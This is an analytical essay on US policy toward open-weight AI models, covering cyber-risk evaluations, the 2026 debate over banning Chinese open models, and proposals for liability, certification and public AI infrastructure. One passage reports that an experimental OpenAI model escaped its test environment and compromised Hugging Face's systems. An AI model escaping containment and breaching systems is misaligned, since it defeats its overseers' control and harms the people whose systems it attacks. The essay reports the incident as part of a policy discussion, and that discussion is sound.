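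One of AISI's two methods used 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty, from problems for people without technical training to challenges for experts. The tasks covered finding vulnerabilities, working out how software functions without seeing its source code, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. The Decoder reported that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a Claude model from February on these tasks.

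If a closed model shows a worrying skill in January, an open one will probably have it by summer. That gives software companies some time to use the closed model to find and fix flaws in their software before everyone has an equivalent, but it is very little time for Congress or for a hospital that updates its computers once a year.

Epoch AI gave a more concrete example on October 29. The makers of the Firefox browser publish the code for a security fix before all users have received the update. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, a newer model from Z.ai, could use such fixes to produce working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to produce and required only one click from the victim.

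This is good evidence that an open model can do real offensive work cheaply. It is weaker evidence of marginal risk, which depends on what the same attacker could have done by other means. Experts can also work backward from a published fix, and an attacker might trick a closed model into helping or buy access to someone else's account. Still, $1,000 is much less than most experts would charge, and nobody can cut off GLM 5.3's users. The marginal risk of cyberattacks looks larger than it did when NTIA wrote its report, though the tests don't show how many more attacks have succeeded.

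Defenders use open models too. In the summer of 2026, according to preliminary accounts that the Atlantic Council cites, an experimental model from OpenAI, a mostly closed developer, escaped from a test environment and compromised the systems of the hosting site Hugging Face. Hugging Face investigated the breach with a Chinese open-weight model running on its own computers, so it could analyze the evidence without sending it to another company. NTIA had described similar benefits in 2024, when security teams were already fine-tuning open models to detect threats in data they did not want to share.

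The Hugging Face case shows that open models can be useful in an emergency, but Hugging Face has unusually skilled staff. Many organizations can't investigate a breach this way or even install updates promptly. Attackers need only one of them to be slow, so they may still have an advantage when defenders have the same model.

### The dispute in Washington

Kimi K3 revived the argument about restrictions in July 2026. Its performance alarmed American companies and officials, and some officials were reportedly considering banning US businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could sanction the Chinese companies that develop them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

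OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules could protect the largest companies from competitors. OpenAI warned about distillation (training on another model's output). Its spokesperson said that progress by Chinese open-weight models was not an argument against openness, but that the United States needed a national framework to evaluate new models and manage the risks. OpenAI had not explained how openness would work under such a framework.

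Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who advised the Biden White House and signed the 2024 civil society letter, told Axios that losing access to the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a ban would remove much of what Garcia's argument about research relies on.

Technology companies replied with their own letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated July 24, 2026. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed it. Their arguments about cost, competition and outside scrutiny are much the same as those of Garcia and colleagues. The companies admit that developers lose control of models after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need comparable models.

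Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the most prominent holdout. Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He added that barring American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

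He proposed stricter controls on chip exports to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He doubted the industry letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accused Anthropic in its headline of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good.

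Both sides had money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open ones. That is a reason to check their arguments, but Amodei's argument against a ban on business use seems sound whatever his motives.

Amodei's testing proposal challenges Garcia's position more than a ban would, because it treats open and closed models alike and is meant to produce the evidence Garcia asks for. The two men differ on what to do until that evidence exists. Garcia's 2024 statements favor allowing release until someone demonstrates a marginal risk, although the comment also recommends a voluntary certification scheme with tests before release. Amodei would have developers of the most capable models test them before release.

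The same test could also affect the two kinds of developer differently. If a closed model fails, the developer can add filters and monitoring on its servers and try again. The developer of an open model has to change the model itself, and the fix has to survive other people's fine-tuning. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make this easier. He also admits that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's cooperation. Without it, an American test might mainly hold back American open models while Chinese ones remained available.

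The ban did not happen that summer. In September, Mozilla, which had signed the industry letter, wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". The industry was still worried in December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

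Neither Garcia nor Public Knowledge appears to have taken a public position on the proposed restrictions. Public Knowledge did not sign the industry letter, but on September 9 it joined 27 other groups in asking President Trump to publish his administration's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before their wider release. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the groups objected that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, but they did not say whether the government should restrict open weights.

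## What Garcia would have government do instead of restricting release

The 2024 comment ends with a plan for regulating AI, much of which applies to closed models as well as open ones. Garcia and colleagues want rules that are clear, scalable and flexible. Clarity matters most to people who can't afford lawyers, because a large company can cope with an ambiguous rule or even exploit it. Scalable rules would be less demanding for noncommercial projects, developers with little computing power, and deploying companies with few users or a low market value. Flexible rules would not name particular technologies, so regulators could adapt them later.

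Clarity and flexibility conflict to some extent, since it is hard to plan around a rule that keeps changing. The authors would address this partly by having regulators who already know a sector handle the harms they can foresee there, while a new central AI body keeps up with the technology. The authors don't say which regulator would prevail when a general-purpose model gives medical advice.

Garcia and colleagues want a developer's responsibility to depend on its resources, the risks of its product and how open it is, but these factors can conflict. A two-person team might release a very open and very dangerous model, and Garcia and colleagues give no rule for weighing the team's limited resources against the danger.

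### Who should prevent which harm

Garcia would have government place responsibility for a harm on whoever can best prevent it. The developer is usually best placed to fix a bias that a model picked up from its training data. But once the developer has documented the bias, the deployer that builds the model into a product may be able to work around it more easily, because the deployer knows who will use the product and for what. If neither company can realistically prevent a misuse such as fraud, the person who commits it would be responsible.

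Garcia argues that a company able to sell a product built on a complex model should also have, or be able to get, the expertise to check that model. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, complains in its model product-liability bill that developers use contracts to shift liability to deployers who have limited ability to test the AI model. That is a fair complaint about closed models. A deployer that has the weights can test the model as often as it likes, so Garcia's demand is more reasonable when the model is open.

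### The certification proposal

If a defective power tool injures someone, the manufacturer usually can't escape liability by printing a disclaimer on the box, but courts have generally let software companies disclaim liability in their licenses. Garcia and colleagues quote such disclaimers from Microsoft Windows and from the GPL, a common open-source license. They think this approach is too lenient for AI, which may drive a car or recommend a treatment, and they want the law to hold AI developers to a higher standard than other software makers.

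For open models, they propose a safe harbor, a rule that reduces liability for those who meet stated conditions:

1. Before release, the developer can submit the model for testing against safety and ethical standards.
2. If the model passes, the developer has met its duty of care and gets lenient treatment, much like that of traditional software.
3. A developer who skips certification can still release the model, but is "strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable harms". Strict liability means legal responsibility for harm without proof of carelessness.
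4. The certificate would probably need periodic review and renewal.

The paper compares this process to safety standards for cars and drugs, but complying with those standards gives companies less legal protection. Under the federal car-safety statute it cites, meeting a safety standard does not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a drug's warnings even though federal regulators had approved the label.

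Their legal support for strict liability is also incomplete. They quote a passage about manufacturing defects, where one unit comes out wrong. Bad advice from a model is more like a design defect, because every copy has the same flaw. The passage describes the Third Restatement, a summary of American tort law, whose test for design defects is whether a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. That test is closer to ordinary carelessness, and strict liability for a model's advice would go further.

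### A dangerous dose

Suppose a clinic uses software that recommends drug doses. The software runs on a language model, which recommends a dose that is dangerous for people with weak kidneys. A doctor follows the recommendation, the patient ends up in intensive care, and the patient sues. The outcome depends on who supplied the model:

| Defendant | Treatment under the 2024 proposal | What the authors leave open |
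|---|---|---|
| Closed developer | A higher standard than ordinary software, plus the extra duties of staying closed | Whether that standard is strict liability, and whether certification could reduce it |
| Certified open developer | Has met its duty of care, so its disclaimer probably holds | Whether a general certificate covers medical use, or a flaw the developer learns about later |
| Uncertified hobbyist | Strictly liable if the harm was reasonably foreseeable | Whether medical use of a general model is foreseeable, and whether small size reduces the damages |
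| Deployer | Responsible for checking the model and obeying the law | Whether it is liable without carelessness, can rely on the certificate, or shares the bill with the developer |

The first row matters because if "a higher standard" for closed developers means something weaker than strict liability, a hobbyist who shares a model faces harsher treatment than a company that keeps one secret. Garcia and colleagues surely don't intend this. They probably mean strict liability to be the default for everyone, with certification as a privilege for open developers, but they use "strictly liable" only for uncertified open models.

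The patient could also receive no compensation. A certified developer could rely on its disclaimer, and the deployer might be a small company without insurance. The hobbyist would owe the full amount but probably couldn't pay it.

### Who could afford a certificate

The proposal leaves out who would do the testing, what it would cost and who would pay. Its principle of scalability suggests that a university should pay less than Meta, and perhaps nothing, but somebody would still have to run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a similar point about another proposal, which relied on private assessors who would have to start from scratch. It thought government testing might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading labs. Open models are far more numerous, and if every modified version needed its own certificate, the 1,700 public fine-tunes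 of Qwen3-8B alone would overwhelm a small testing office.

Strict liability discourages people in proportion to what they have to lose. An anonymous hobbyist with no savings might ignore it, as might a foreign company beyond the reach of American courts. But a university with an endowment can't ignore it, and its lawyers may well advise against releasing an uncertified model. Nonprofits and universities make many of the most open models, so the proposal could discourage the releases its authors value most. This is its most serious flaw, because they want open models in order to lower barriers to entry.

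They could repair it by following their own principle and exempting small noncommercial developers, while keeping commercial deployers liable for the products they sell. Public Knowledge has since moved somewhat in this direction. Its *Hopes and Fears for President Trump’s AI Action Plan* (July 2025) places liability on companies with the resources and ability to protect the public. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would impose strict liability on developers of the most advanced models and void contracts that make others cover those developers' losses. A rule like that would spare most hobbyists, but it would not give open developers the same reward for submitting to tests.

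### When someone changes the model

A certificate can reliably cover only the version of a model that testers examined. Anyone can then fine-tune the certified model, perhaps removing its refusals or training it on bad medical data. Garcia and colleagues want certificates renewed so that models stay safe "as they evolve", but most changes to an open model happen on other people's computers. They don't say whether someone who modifies a model becomes a new, uncertified developer, or whether the original developer is responsible for old copies after a certificate lapses.

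The simplest solution would be to tie each certificate to one exact version of a model and make anyone who changes that version responsible for the change. This would protect the original developer, but it would put hobbyists who fine-tune models back under strict liability. It would also be too lenient on developers who release models whose safeguards are easy to remove, unless the test includes attempts to remove them.

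Public Knowledge had already warned in its *AI Accountability Comments* to NTIA that certification could become a mere "trust seal", and Garcia repeated the warning in his March 2025 filing on the AI Action Plan. He wanted certifications and audits to be enforceable and part of broader consumer protection. That standard is sound, but the 2024 safe harbor does not yet have enough detail to meet it.

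New America's Open Technology Institute, which had signed the same civil society letter as Public Knowledge, was more cautious about liability. In comments filed the same day as Garcia's, Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) admitted that they had no easy solution. They wanted the government to continue the consultations it had begun under its 2023 cybersecurity strategy and to develop a standard of care with open models in mind. In the meantime, the same basic requirements would apply to all foundation models.

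Trivedi and Meysenburg favor common requirements because "open" has no settled meaning, so a law that treats open models differently invites companies to argue over the label. This is a problem for Garcia and colleagues, who treat openness as a spectrum but don't say how far along it a model must be to qualify for the safe harbor. If releasing the weights is enough, Meta or Moonshot could get lenient treatment while keeping its training data secret. Trivedi and Meysenburg avoid this problem but offer much less to developers who want to know their legal position.

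### Public computing power, data and models

By 2025 Garcia's emphasis had moved from liability to public investment. His filings cite a white paper by the Public AI Network (2024), the group he helped to found, and his March 2025 filing asks the federal government to invest in three things:

- **Computing power.** National centers at laboratories, universities or agencies would let people train and run models without depending on Big Tech, and states could offer smaller facilities through schools and libraries. Garcia supported the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot that gives researchers computing power and data, but wanted to extend access to small businesses and individuals.
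- **Data.** The Library of Congress and universities could prepare public datasets for training. Garcia also opposed expanding copyright to cover AI training, arguing that expensive licenses would drive out small companies and nonprofits.
- **Models.** Agencies and national laboratories would build some models themselves rather than buy them all, and could release them openly. This would reduce the government's dependence on vendors whose systems it can't easily inspect or replace.

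Garcia compares these investments to rural electrification and the interstate highways. He cites the internet as a cautionary example. The government paid for its early development, but private companies later took over much of the infrastructure, and he blames that takeover for slow and expensive broadband. Highways suggest that public infrastructure can help many businesses at once, but a road lasts for decades, while AI chips need replacing every few years. The filing includes no budget, so it is hard to tell whether he has in mind a resource for researchers or a real alternative to companies that spend billions on data centers.

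In an earlier filing to the Department of Energy, signed for Public Knowledge (2024), Garcia supported open release of the department's scientific models but recommended attempts to break them, rigorous safety tests and phased release. He also accepted that some AI applications justify limits on access. His advice for government models was stricter than the 2024 comment's rule for private developers, who could skip certification and accept the liability.

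He would also use tax breaks, grants and public recognition to encourage companies to open their technology, even if only in part. But government could end up paying companies for what they would do anyway. Amazon doesn't need a tax break to publish weights if doing so already helps it sell cloud computing. Subsidies for releasing training data and code, which companies are more reluctant to share, would probably do more to increase openness.

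Public Knowledge also recommended that the government favor open source in its purchasing. The *Hopes and Fears* post argues that this would save money and let agencies inspect, customize and securely run their models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Open Source Initiative backed the idea, as did Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had more to gain from it. The government is a large enough customer to influence what developers release. But if a model counts as open source when only its weights are public, the government will mostly buy freeware. If the full training data must be public too, it will have few strong models to choose from.

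### Why weights may need public infrastructure

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) explain in *If open source is to win, it must go public* why open weights and public investment belong together. Weights do nothing until someone runs them on expensive hardware, adapts them and builds a usable service around them. They compare this to a free library so large that readers can't find a book without hiring a private guide. They therefore want public money for running and adapting models as well as training them, and accountable institutions to host them. Tan belongs to the Public AI Network, so this support comes from an ally of Garcia's.

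One objection is that commercial hosts already offer open models cheaply. Tan and colleagues reply that a company can withdraw what it now provides, and they name Meta as a risk. They were right about Meta, which released its first closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. But the newsletter also reports that the supply of open models continued without much disruption, so the market has so far held up better than they feared.

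They have better evidence on who supplies the popular models. In May 2025, people were downloading Meta's Llama 3.1-8B about six million times a month and Ai2's much more open OLMo 2-7B about 29,000 times. Public hosting might narrow that gap a little, but probably only if the more open models also improved.

Tan and colleagues cite GPS, the Hubble telescope and the physics laboratory CERN in response to the worry that public AI would be slow, wasteful and easy for special interests to capture. These examples show that public projects can succeed, but they are hand-picked.

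The CUNY AI Lab at the City University of New York is a modest example of public provision. It runs open-weight models on a fixed budget so that faculty and graduate students can experiment without paying commercial rates. In July 2026, a million output tokens cost $30 from GPT-5.5 and $0.87 from DeepSeek V4 Pro. The lab controls its service, but private companies still make the models, so Garcia wants public models as well.

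### What Washington has taken up

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 had a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*. In Public Knowledge's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, Garcia praised this support, along with the plan's work on evaluating models and its research into how they work and how to control them.

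He was much harsher about the rest, calling the plan "action without vision or direction" and its deregulation a handout to entrenched companies. He thought its answers to shortages of data, computing power and research talent were "severely lacking". Trump's speech that evening had defended the right to read and learn, including for AI training, but Garcia noted that the plan didn't mention copyright. The plan officially encouraged open models but lacked the public investment that his own program called for to make them competitive.

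The proposal for a central regulator has fared worse. The White House's legislative framework of March 20, 2026 would leave oversight to existing agencies and create no new AI body, according to The Fulcrum. Garcia and colleagues also support using sector regulators. The framework would also shield developers when third parties misuse their models, while Garcia and colleagues would excuse developers only where preventing the misuse isn't viable. Public Knowledge was still asking Congress for a digital regulator in April 2026.

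Certification in exchange for lower liability has attracted more interest, though not specifically for open models. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described a plan under which companies could volunteer for certification by independent organizations and get some legal protection in return. According to an advocate's article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a bipartisan House bill of 2026 called the Great American AI Act builds on this model. The Consumer Federation of America objected that the bill would let AI companies act with impunity and often stop states from protecting their residents (*CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”*).

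Another bill, the AI LEAD Act, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. Developers could face strict liability, and deployers could face claims over unauthorized modifications, as the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains. In the clinic case, the deployer could ask to be dismissed from the suit if the developer was available and solvent. That answers a question Garcia and colleagues left open. But the provision on unauthorized modifications fits open models poorly, because their licenses usually authorize modification in advance.

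Existing federal testing differs greatly from the public certificate Garcia and colleagues had in mind. Executive Order 14409 created a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the administration was considering extending its unpublished testing framework to open models.
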